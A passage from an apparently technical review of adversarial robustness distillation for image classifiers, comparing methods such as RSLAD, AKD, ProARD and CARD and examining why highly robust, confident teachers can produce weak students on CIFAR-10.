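In a second experiment, which isolates the effect of the labels better, Zi and colleagues kept RSLAD's losses and changed only the source of the soft labels. With an ordinary teacher, the ResNet-18 student had 42.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points less than with plain adversarial training on hard labels. With label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the probability from the right class to the others, the student reached 47.9% at its best point in training and 43.9% at the end. With the robust teacher, it reached 51.5% at its best point and 51.3% at the end. The ordinary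 teacher's labels were soft too, so softness alone does not explain why the robust teacher's labels help.

### IAD, AdaAD and IGDM

Three other methods keep the same general plan and each change one part of it.

IAD, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2021, adjusts the weight on the teacher's label for each image. This weight is the probability that the teacher assigns to the correct class on the attacked image, raised to a power $\beta$. The remaining weight goes to the student's own prediction on the clean image. For example, if the teacher assigns the correct class a probability of 20% and $\beta = 1$, the teacher's label gets 20% of the weight and the student's prediction gets 80%.

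AdaAD changes the search for adversarial examples by including the teacher in the optimisation (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025, *ProARD*). It uses PGD to find the point where student and teacher disagree most, with both networks receiving the perturbed image. Zi and colleagues had tried a similar comparison in RSLAD, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.5% to 49.8%, so this change doesn't help in every setting.

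IGDM, short for indirect gradient distillation module, adds a loss term that trains the student's output to change as the teacher's does when the image changes. The term compares the change in each network's output between two perturbed copies of an image, which approximates matching the networks' gradients without computing them.

### Teachers and students of the same size

Most of this work aims to make small networks robust. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, asked whether distillation also helps when the student is as large as its teacher. Their method, adversarial knowledge distillation (AKD), is adversarial training with a mixed target,

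$$\alpha\,T(x') + (1-\alpha)\,y,$$

so it uses the teacher's output on the attacked image and corrects it with the true label. The table shows ResNet-18 students under AutoAttack.

| Teacher (also ResNet-18) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 47.0% | 56.9% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary | 86.3% | 44.6% | 62.1% | 19.6% |
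| Trained on a single-step attack | 83.8% | 47.1% | 58.4% | 23.4% |
| Trained on PGD | 82.7% | 47.7% | 56.9% | 24.6% |

An ordinary teacher raised clean accuracy but didn't make the student more robust. The best robust teacher added 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, which is small but about four times the standard deviation over four runs. The gain on CIFAR-100 was 4.9 points, but the network without a teacher was weak, given that Zi and colleagues got 23.9% from TRADES on the same architecture.

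Maroto and colleagues found that AKD also improved a much stronger network, a WideResNet-28 whose training already included generated images, weight averaging and strong augmentation. On CIFAR-10, a student of the same design reached 61.2% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 58.2% for the original network, and its clean accuracy was 0.6 points higher. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 29.6% to 30.7%.

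A student can therefore end up more robust than its teacher. Zi and colleagues found the same with RSLAD, where a ResNet-18 teacher with 49.2% accuracy under AutoAttack produced a ResNet-18 student with 50.8%. In that case, the student runs its own adversarial training rather than simply copying the teacher's behaviour under attack, and the teacher supplies better targets than the hard labels.

### The ensemble that AutoAttack may have overrated

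Maroto and colleagues also trained a student on the average output of four teachers that differed only in their random starting weights. With four PGD-trained teachers, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.7% to 48.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.6% to 24.9% on CIFAR-100. Four teachers trained on the single-step attack, which takes less compute, helped more on CIFAR-100, where they raised the student's accuracy from 23.4% to 24.6%.

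To see whether the four teachers were more robust together, they attacked the ensemble itself:

| | Clean | PGD, seven steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 84.22% | 53.56% | 46.99% |
| Average of four | 81.86% | 52.74% | 51.58% |

The ensemble was less accurate than a single network on clean images and under PGD, yet seemed 4.6 points more robust under AutoAttack. The single network's accuracy was 6.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the ensemble's was only 1.2 points lower. Maroto and colleagues doubted the 4.6-point gain, noting that AutoAttack's black-box attacks had been ineffective, and called for adaptive black-box attacks that take the ensemble into account.

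The gradient-based attacks may have failed too. On a single robust network, such as the one by Carmon and colleagues, the black-box attack Square adds almost nothing to them, so a failure of Square alone would not normally weaken AutoAttack by five points. An adaptive test could run the targeted attack on the average of the four networks' logits, and also try perturbations that fool most of the networks separately.

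The doubt concerns only the teachers, because each student is a single network and its 48.0% comes from an attack on that network. The student's score is also not evidence that the ensemble had much extra robustness to pass on.

### Choosing among several teachers

Ullah, Zaidi and Munir (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, went back to students that see only clean images. They trained four teachers, one each on FGSM, two variants of it and PGD. For every image, the student learns from a weighted average of their outputs. Teacher $i$ gets the weight

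$$w_i = \frac{1+c_i}{\sum_j (1+c_j)},$$

where $c_i$ is the cosine similarity between the teacher's logits and the student's. Ullah and colleagues describe this as favouring the most reliable teacher. But the formula doesn't use the true label, so it favours the teacher that agrees most with the student, even when both are wrong. The preference is also mild. Of two teachers with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the first gets 56% of the weight.

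On MNIST, with a perturbation of 0.1, their student had 95.6% accuracy under FGSM and 93.0% under PGD. They tested it with the four kinds of attack that the teachers had trained on, and reported no results for AutoAttack or an adaptive attack.

Their other results suggest that the attacks weren't working properly. A student of the PGD-trained teacher alone had 90.9% accuracy under PGD but only 40.9% under FGSM, the weaker attack. If a single step finds adversarial examples that PGD missed for half the test images, the student's true robust accuracy can't be close to 90.9%. For three of the four attacks, the paper also gives a teacher and its student the same figures to two decimal places, so it is unclear which network they describe. Ullah and colleagues mention testing perturbations on a clone of the attacked model. If the perturbations behind their scores were made on a different network,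 the scores measure transfer, not white-box robustness.

In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) gave each student two teachers, an ordinary one to label the clean images and a robust one to label the attacked images. They built on information bottleneck distillation, a method named after the idea that a network should keep only the information in an image that predicts its class. In practice, the student matches the robust teacher's soft labels and internal features on attacked images. Learned weights determine which teacher layer guides which student layer.

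Takahashi and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, the student matches only the robust teacher's features, and in the second it matches both teachers' features. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a student of the ResNet-18 type:

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher only | 83.3% | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| Two teachers, robust features | 84.1% | 54.7% | 51.7% |
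| Two teachers, both sets of features | 84.0% | 54.8% | 51.9% |

The second teacher raised clean accuracy by about 0.8 points and left robustness unchanged, since the 0.1-point differences under AutoAttack are too small to be meaningful. Under another training setup, the two-teacher students were 0.4 points less robust than the one-teacher student. Under the setup in the table, the layer weights all became equal after about a dozen epochs, but they still helped the two-teacher students, whose accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about half a point without them.

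Takahashi and colleagues tested their method with FGSM, PGD, a Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, none of which was designed for it. AutoAttack is a reasonable check for a single fixed network. Five years earlier, RSLAD had reached 83.4% accuracy on clean images and 51.5% under AutoAttack with the same kind of teacher and nearly the same student architecture, so progress with students of this size has been slow.

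### Many students from one training run

All the methods so far train one student at a time, which takes a lot of compute for a company that needs networks for many devices. ProARD, by Mousavi and colleagues, trains one large network whose layers can be narrowed or removed, giving more than $10^{19}$ possible smaller networks that share its weights. It first trains the full network with TRADES, then uses it as the teacher. In each later step, some of the smaller networks learn from it with the RSLAD losses.

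Mousavi and colleagues varied only the width of the students' layers at first, then the depth as well, and finally the inner width of each block. On CIFAR-10, this raised the best student's robust accuracy by up to 14 points over sampling students at random, which had worked badly.

The best students were about as robust as networks trained separately. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 student from ProARD had 54.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 52.6% for separate training with either RSLAD or TRADES. On CIFAR-100, it had 25.9%, compared with 26.5% for RSLAD. The small MobileNet students were also slightly ahead of RSLAD on CIFAR-10 and slightly behind on CIFAR-100. ProARD's students also had more weights, about a quarter more in the case of the CIFAR-10 MobileNet.

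Mousavi and colleagues tested these students only with FGSM and PGD, without AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. In the experiments by Zi and colleagues, distilled students were four to five points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, so gaps of one or two points could easily change under AutoAttack.

Their claim that covering 50 devices takes 60 times less computation than RSLAD also needs care. It would mean that the whole run takes less computation than training one average RSLAD student, although the run includes 300 epochs for the teacher and 360 for the students.

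### The teacher's share

Goldblum and colleagues also ran ARD with ordinary teachers, which lets us separate the effect of the teacher's robustness from that of the student's own adversarial training. The table shows the robust accuracy of MobileNetV2 students under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10.

| ResNet-18 teacher | Student trains on clean images | Student trains on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 44.6% |
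| Adversarially trained | 38.2% | 50.2% |

A robust teacher and adversarial training of the student each provide most of the robustness gained by using both, so their effects overlap. A robust teacher adds 38.2 points if the student trains on clean images, but only 5.6 if it trains on attacked ones. The student's adversarial training adds 44.6 points with an ordinary teacher and 12.0 with a robust one.

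With a larger teacher, the student's own training matters even more relative to the teacher's robustness. When the teacher was the TRADES WideResNet, robust accuracy was 21.7% for a student trained on clean images and 50.4% for one trained on attacked images, a gain of almost 29 points. Replacing that teacher with an ordinary WideResNet lowered robust accuracy by only 7.9 points.

A MobileNetV2 trained adversarially on hard labels, without a teacher, reached 46.9% robust accuracy. Distillation from robust teachers raised this by about 3.5 points, while distillation from ordinary teachers lowered it by two to four. Distillation also helped under AutoAttack, where RSLAD beat TRADES by two to three points on CIFAR-10 and AKD beat adversarial training by one to three.

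Adversarial training supplies nearly all the robustness of a student that trains on attacked images, and a good teacher adds a few points. A student that sees only clean images gets all its robustness from the teacher, which got it from adversarial training. Clean distillation can therefore let many students benefit from one teacher's adversarial training, but their robustness is lower and less predictable than if they had trained on attacked images themselves.

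## Why do some robust teachers produce weak students?

A robust teacher can produce a weak student if it gives confident labels to images that the student can't learn to classify robustly. The student memorises those images instead, and its robust accuracy on new images falls late in training. Lee and Chung proposed this explanation in 2026, and their experiments on CIFAR-10 support it well. But a different explanation, which they had published a few months earlier, also fits most of the results. They also didn't test images wider than 64 pixels.

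### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, robust test accuracy peaks early and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Extra images prevented this problem in Carmon and colleagues' student. In a typical run of 200 epochs, the learning rate drops tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150, and a ResNet-18 is usually most robust between epochs 100 and 120.

Lee and Chung compared the best and last checkpoints of such networks under 20-step PGD, over ten runs. With plain adversarial training, 10.2% of the test images were classified correctly at the best checkpoint but incorrectly at the last, and 3.3% changed in the other direction. With TRADES, the shares were 7.3% and 3.7%. The last checkpoint still classified over 95% of the newly misclassified images correctly without a perturbation, but almost none with a perturbation of 8/255. Its decision boundary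 had therefore moved too close to these images.

Lee and Chung mostly report each student's robustness at the end of training rather than at its best checkpoint, so their figures reflect any robustness it lost after its peak.

### More robust teachers, less robust students

In 2021, Zi and colleagues reported that a student's robustness rose with its teacher's strength until the teacher was moderately larger than the student, then fell. They called this robust saturation. The usual explanation is a capacity gap, meaning that a small student can't copy a much larger network.

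*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) tested this explanation with 15 RobustBench networks as teachers and ResNet-18 students. The table shows four of the teachers, from Chen and Lee, Rebuffi and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues, and Gowal and colleagues. The last three teachers were trained on generated images. The students were trained with RSLAD, and all accuracies were measured on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

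| Teacher | Weights | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Lee | 46 million | 56.9% | 52.2% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 267 million | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 366 million | 73.7% | 44.1% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 36 million | 63.4% | 41.1% |

A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher scored 46.5%, which is better than the student of the most robust teacher. Teacher size doesn't explain the pattern, because the smallest of the four teachers had the weakest student, while a teacher seven times as large had a good one.

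### Images that no student learns

Lee and Chung looked for the cause in the training images. For each student architecture, they identified the images that the network never learns to classify robustly:

1. Train the architecture in six ways: with plain adversarial training, with TRADES, and with ARD from each of the four teachers above.
2. Repeat each kind of training with ten random seeds, which gives 60 networks.
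3. Keep the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy from each run, so that late overfitting doesn't affect the result.
4. Attack all 50,000 training images with ten-step PGD on every network.
5. Call an image robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks get it wrong, and learnable if all 60 get it right.

| Student architecture | Unlearnable images | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
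| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

Larger networks leave far fewer images unlearned, so whether an image is unlearnable depends on the architecture. The counts in the last row may be wrong, because Lee and Chung give the same two counts for CIFAR-100, and one pair is probably a copying error.

The student can fit the "unlearnable" images. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of these images and trained a ResNet-18 on the whole training set. It reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled labels, and its test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels. When they instead shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, test accuracy was much lower. The correct labels of the unlearnable images therefore taught the network almost nothing that it could use on new images.

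### How a confident label leads to memorised noise

Lee and Chung built a simple model of data to explain why this depends on the teacher. Each example consists of several patches. One patch contains a signal that reveals the class, and the others contain random noise. In most examples the signal is a feature $u$, and in a few it is another feature, $v$. The student is a two-layer network whose weights cannot respond to $v$, so in the $v$ examples it can respond only to noise.

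There are two robust teachers. The confident one recognises both features. The uncertain one recognises only $u$ and gives each class a probability of one half on the $v$ examples.

Let $q$ be the probability that the teacher gives the right class, and $s$ the probability that the student gives it. As with the cat photograph in the previous section, each training step pushes the student's score in proportion to the target minus the output, which is $q - s$ here. Training then goes as follows:

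1. On the $u$ examples, $q$ is close to 1 for both teachers. All these examples push the student towards the same feature, so it learns $u$ early. Once $s$ is also close to 1, the push fades.
2. On a $v$ example, the student starts with $s \approx 0.5$. With the confident teacher, the push is about $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and learning $u$ does nothing to reduce it.
3. The student can raise its score on this example only by responding to the noise in the other patches. It slowly adjusts its weights to that particular noise until it has memorised the example.
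4. With the uncertain teacher, the push on a $v$ example is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. If the student starts to respond to the noise, $s$ moves away from 0.5 and the push reverses.

An attacker can exploit memorised noise on other images. Suppose the student has memorised one patch of noise whose values have standard deviation $\sigma_n$. An attacker who changes each value in a new image's noise patch by $\epsilon$ can shift the student's response by about $0.8\,\epsilon/\sigma_n$ times its response to the memorised patch. In the model, $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sigma_n$, so this shift can outweigh the signal from $u$.

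The theorems show that, with both adversarial training and distillation, the student learns $u$ with high probability. If the training set has no $v$ examples, the robust error of plain adversarial training approaches zero. A few $v$ examples are enough to raise it to about 50% or more, because the student memorises the noise of at least one of them. Distillation from the confident teacher fails in the same way, because that teacher's labels are practically hard labels. With the uncertain teacher, the robust error approaches zero, even if training continues well after the other students have memorised noise.

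These results depend on strong assumptions:

- Lee and Chung fix the student's response to $v$ at zero. They don't derive this limit from the student's size, and a real small network may be able to learn a difficult feature partly.
- The number of values in a patch must exceed the square of the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, that is 2.5 billion values, whereas a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.
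- Only a handful of examples may be unlearnable. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, about 10% are.
- The teachers are either almost certain or completely undecided on the $v$ examples, so the theorems don't cover anything in between.
- The robust error counts only new $u$ examples. The student has no way to classify new $v$ examples.
- During training, the attack may change only the signal patch, but at test time it may change everything.

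The last assumption matters most because real adversarial training also perturbs the noise, which should penalise a student for relying on it. Memorisation may therefore be less harmful in practice than in the model. Lee and Chung argue that a failure under such an easy training attack shows that the teacher's labels are the cause, but a proof with the full attack would be more convincing.

Their simulation suggests that the condition on the number of values isn't essential. It used 200 examples and patches of 100 values, far fewer than the 40,000 the theorem would require. As the share of $v$ examples grew, the confident teacher's students reached 100% robust accuracy in training, but their robust accuracy collapsed on new examples. The uncertain teacher's students stayed robust.

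### Replacing learnable images with unlearnable ones

To test the idea on photographs, Lee and Chung built training sets from CIFAR-10's learnable images and replaced up to 20% of the images with unlearnable ones. They then trained ResNet-18 networks using plain adversarial training, a confident teacher (Gowal and colleagues' network), or an uncertain teacher (Chen and Lee's network).

Both under plain adversarial training and with the confident teacher, robust test accuracy fell as the share of unlearnable images rose, and the gap between training and test accuracy widened. With the uncertain teacher, test accuracy was stable even when 20% of the images were unlearnable. The uncertain teacher's student never reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, which suggests that it did not fit the unlearnable ones.

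Replacing images also removes useful ones, which could lower accuracy by itself. But this can't be the main cause of the drop, because the uncertain teacher's student trained on the same sets and lost little accuracy.

Changing the perturbation budget gives a second test, because fewer images are unlearnable at a smaller budget. The table shows the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 students trained with the same two teachers.

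| Budget | Unlearnable images | Uncertain teacher | Confident teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.2% | 79.5% | 0.7 |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.0% | 65.5% | 6.6 |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.4% | 52.3% | 11.0 |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.5% | 41.9% | 13.6 |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.1% | 35.3% | 12.8 |

The choice of teacher hardly matters when almost no images are unlearnable. The explanation predicts this, but a larger budget also changes other things, such as how often an attack on the student affects the teacher.

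### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

Lee and Chung turned their explanation into a rule for choosing teachers. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For class probabilities $p_c$ it is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

which is 0 for complete certainty and $\ln 10 = 2.30$ for ten equally likely classes. Under the rule, the best teacher is the one with the highest average entropy on attacked versions of the unlearnable images.

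Training 60 networks to find those images would take a lot of compute, so Lee and Chung instead train one network adversarially, take its best checkpoint and use the training images that it misclassifies. They tested the rule on 19 published robust networks and report a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy. The teacher's own robust accuracy was not a useful predictor. They describe its correlation with student robustness as negative in one place and absent in another.

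They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. The confident teacher, a larger network by Gowal and colleagues, has 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and an entropy of 0.059, which corresponds to giving one class about 99% of the probability. The uncertain teacher, by Chen and Lee, has 57.7% accuracy and an entropy of 1.882, which is consistent with giving one class 46% of the probability and each of the others 6%.

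| Method | Confident teacher, AutoAttack | Loss after peak (points) | Uncertain teacher, AutoAttack | Loss after peak (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 8.04 | 49.62% | 0.40 |
| IAD | 40.49% | 7.62 | 48.66% | 0.71 |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 7.42 | 49.86% | 0.31 |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 8.03 | 52.08% | 0.50 |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 5.06 | 52.73% | 0.71 |
| Average | 40.68% | 7.23 | 50.59% | 0.53 |

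The less robust teacher, which was also the less confident one, produced students that were almost ten points more robust, at about the same clean accuracy (85.10% against 84.33%). The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method, since the worst method with this teacher beat the best method with the confident one.

Early stopping would probably close about half of this gap. At the end of training, the students' average accuracy under PGD was 42.5% with the confident teacher and 55.0% with the uncertain one, a difference of 12.5 points. If Lee and Chung measured the peaks with the same attack, adding back the accuracy lost after the peak gives 49.7% and 55.5%, a difference of 5.8 points. The confident teacher's students were therefore already behind at their peak, before most of the robust overfitting took place.

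The two teachers also differ in size, training data and training method, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. The correlation across 19 teachers is better evidence, but it doesn't show that entropy on the unlearnable images matters more than entropy on other images. A teacher that is uncertain about the unlearnable images may be less confident in general, and entropy averaged over all training images might predict student robustness equally well.

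### Attacks that don't transfer to the teacher

Lee and Chung (2025) attributed weak students to how the teacher responds to attacks on the student. They argued that if a perturbation disrupts the student's predictions but doesn't change the teacher's confidence, the teacher's label is a poor training target for the student.

They call a training image transferable if the student's perturbation $\delta_S$ moves the teacher's output at least as close to its output under its own worst perturbation $\delta_T$ as to its clean output:

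$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big) \ \ge\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big).$$

Suppose there are two possible classes, and a teacher gives "cat" a probability of 90% on a clean image and 50% under the teacher's own worst perturbation. If the student's perturbation lowers the teacher's probability to 60%, the resulting prediction has a divergence of 0.31 from the clean prediction and 0.02 from the worst-case prediction, and the image is transferable. If the student's perturbation lowers the probability only to 85%, the divergences are 0.01 and 0.27, and the image is not transferable.

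The share of training images that were transferable was 98% with Chen and Lee's teacher but only 15% with Gowal and colleagues' teacher. Lee and Chung also trained students on different halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how much the students' predictions under attack differed, which they call adversarial variance. It was about 50 times higher with Gowal and colleagues' teacher. Lee and Chung argue that confident labels raise this variance and that high variance causes robust overfitting.

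One of their experiments changed only the confidence of the labels. They mixed increasing amounts of the true label into the outputs of one of the good teachers, the one by Rebuffi and colleagues. Adversarial variance rose steadily, and robust overfitting increased with it. This is the clearest evidence that confident labels cause the harm, because the teacher stayed the same.

Their remedy is to weight each image in the distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked image, so images on which the teacher stays confident get little weight. The weighting needs no attack on the teacher, so it adds no computation. Lee and Chung applied it to IGDM, and the table shows accuracy under AutoAttack. The teacher for the last two rows is by Wang and colleagues.

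| Dataset, student and teacher | TRADES, no teacher | IGDM | IGDM with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Bartoldson and colleagues | 46.5% | 44.9% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Gowal and colleagues | 46.5% | 44.8% | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2, Bartoldson and colleagues | 46.5% | 43.6% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2, Gowal and colleagues | 46.5% | 44.8% | 48.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues | 22.3% | 24.8% | 27.6% |
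| Tiny-ImageNet, PreActResNet-18, Wang and colleagues | 13.3% | 22.5% | 23.4% |

Weighting improved the students of confident teachers on CIFAR-10, but those teachers still weren't the best choice. With Chen and Lee's larger network as teacher, the student reached 52.6% with plain IGDM, and weighting added only 0.1 points. Even with weighting, a teacher with 57.7% robust accuracy was better for a ResNet-18 than one with 73.7%.

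Part of the gain from weighting would also disappear if the comparison were with a student stopped early. The student trained with RSLAD from Bartoldson and colleagues' network had 47.2% accuracy under PGD, apparently at the end of training, which was 5.4 points below its peak. Its best checkpoint would have had about 52.6%, within a point of the weighted student's 53.4%. Weighting avoids most of this decline without anyone having to choose when to stop training.

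Discarding the non-transferable images altogether worked less well. With this teacher, a student trained on only the 4,839 transferable images, about a tenth of the total, had nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack as a student trained on all 50,000 (44.0% versus 44.4%), but its clean accuracy was 3.6 points lower.

### Early and late checkpoints as teachers

Self-distillation removes the capacity gap, because teacher and student have the same architecture. Lee and Chung trained one ResNet-18 adversarially for 200 epochs and used its most robust checkpoint and its last checkpoint as ARD teachers. The most robust checkpoint, which came earlier in training, reduced robust overfitting in its student, while the last checkpoint made it worse.

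This result supports the link between confident labels and overfitting, but it doesn't fit the two-feature model exactly. In that model, the confident teacher has a real feature that the student can't represent. A ResNet-18 from late in training has no such feature and is confident about the unlearnable images because it has memorised them. If confidence causes the overfitting here too, its source doesn't matter, and a teacher can make a student overfit even when both have the same capacity.

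### Adjusting the teacher to the student

If the trouble is a mismatch between teacher and student, another remedy is to change the teacher. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, do this in three stages:

1. Train a student with an existing method, such as AdaAD, and freeze it.
2. Train the teacher for 20 epochs on the student's predictions. For clean images, the target is the student's output on a copy perturbed to make the right answer easier. For attacked images, the target is the student's output on the clean image, and the attack looks for the point where the teacher differs most from it.
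3. Freeze the new teacher and train the same student with it for another 30 epochs.

A teacher that learns from a weaker student could pick up the student's mistakes. Li and colleagues prove that this won't happen on an image if the student's probability for the right class exceeds that of every other class by a margin $m$ and the divergence between the two networks' predictions is below $m^2/2$. For $m = 0.4$, the limit is 0.08. The theorem doesn't show that the teacher improves.

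One round of CARD raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.03 to 0.85 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but some of this gain came from the longer training. A MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-100 gained the most, and training it for another 30 epochs with the unchanged teacher gave 0.60 of the 0.85 points.

The most informative result comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues retrained the teacher on true labels instead of the student's predictions. A ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100 then reached 23.6% robust accuracy, compared with 28.2% for CARD and 27.9% with the unchanged teacher. Both of Lee and Chung's explanations predict this drop, because hard labels would make a teacher more confident. However, Li and colleagues compared only accuracy, so the teacher's increased confidence is a guess.

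CARD doesn't yet solve the problem of very robust teachers. Its CIFAR-10 teachers have only about 54% accuracy under AutoAttack, lower than any of the four teachers in the first table.

### Telling the explanations apart

Lee and Chung's two explanations agree that confident labels on certain training images cause robust overfitting. Their practical tools are also almost the same. Both use the teacher's entropy on attacked images, in one case to compare teachers and in the other to weight images. The main measurements put the four teachers in the same order:

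| Teacher | Entropy on unlearnable images | Transferable images | Images on which all ten seeds agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Lee | 1.91 | 98% | 89% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1.58 | 68% | 83% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 0.87 | 20% | 70% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 0.20 | 15% | 69% |

The last column, calculated from the counts used for the unlearnable set, gives the share of training images that ten ResNet-18 students of the same teacher either all classified correctly under attack or all got wrong. Students of uncertain teachers agreed more, which supports the idea that confident labels increase variance. The counts come from each student's best checkpoint, so the difference existed before the late decline.

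The explanations differ on which images cause robust overfitting. With Gowal and colleagues' teacher, about 42,500 training images are non-transferable, but only 5,217 are unlearnable for a ResNet-18. An experiment could keep this teacher and replace its labels with uncertain ones only on those 5,217 images. If robust overfitting disappeared, the unlearnable images would be the cause. If most of it remained, confident labels on learnable images would matter too. As a control, the same change could be made on 5,217 learnable but non-transferable images, which should have little effect if the 2026 explanation is right.

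The existing evidence points more to the unlearnable images as the cause than to a lack of transferable examples. In the replacement experiment, the confident teacher did more damage as the share of unlearnable images rose, and the results with shuffled labels show that a student gains almost nothing by fitting these images. Lee and Chung now describe the lack of transferable examples as a symptom. But transferability also depends on the student, since weighting raised the share of transferable images from 20% to 33% with the same teacher. This makes it hard to separate cause from effect.

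A weaker version of the capacity-gap explanation also survives. The student's size should predict the result, even though the teacher's doesn't, because larger students have fewer unlearnable images. A confident teacher should therefore do little harm to a WideResNet-34-10, and an uncertain one might even hold it back. Across ten seeds, students of this size that learned from Chen and Lee's network all failed on the same 9,682 training images, compared with 2,608 for plain adversarial training.

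### Evidence beyond CIFAR-10

The effect is weaker or absent on the other datasets in these studies. On CIFAR-100, students trained with ARD, IAD or AKD from the strong teacher by Wang and colleagues were one to two points less robust than a model trained with TRADES, while students trained with RSLAD, AdaAD or IGDM were more robust. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64×64 pixels, all six methods produced students at least four points more robust than the TRADES model.

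Tiny-ImageNet does contain unlearnable images, since thirty PreActResNet-18 networks all failed on 25,391 of its 100,000 training images. If such images were enough to make a confident teacher harmful, its students should have done badly. But TRADES reached only 13.3% on this dataset, so the students may have learned enough from the teacher to outperform TRADES despite some overfitting. Comparing confident teachers with uncertain ones would be a better test than comparing them with TRADES.

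Li and colleagues also used 64×64 images, from ten Tiny-ImageNet classes. CARD improved the best base method's accuracy under AutoAttack by one percentage point, but that is only five of the 500 test images. None of the three studies tested full-size photographs.
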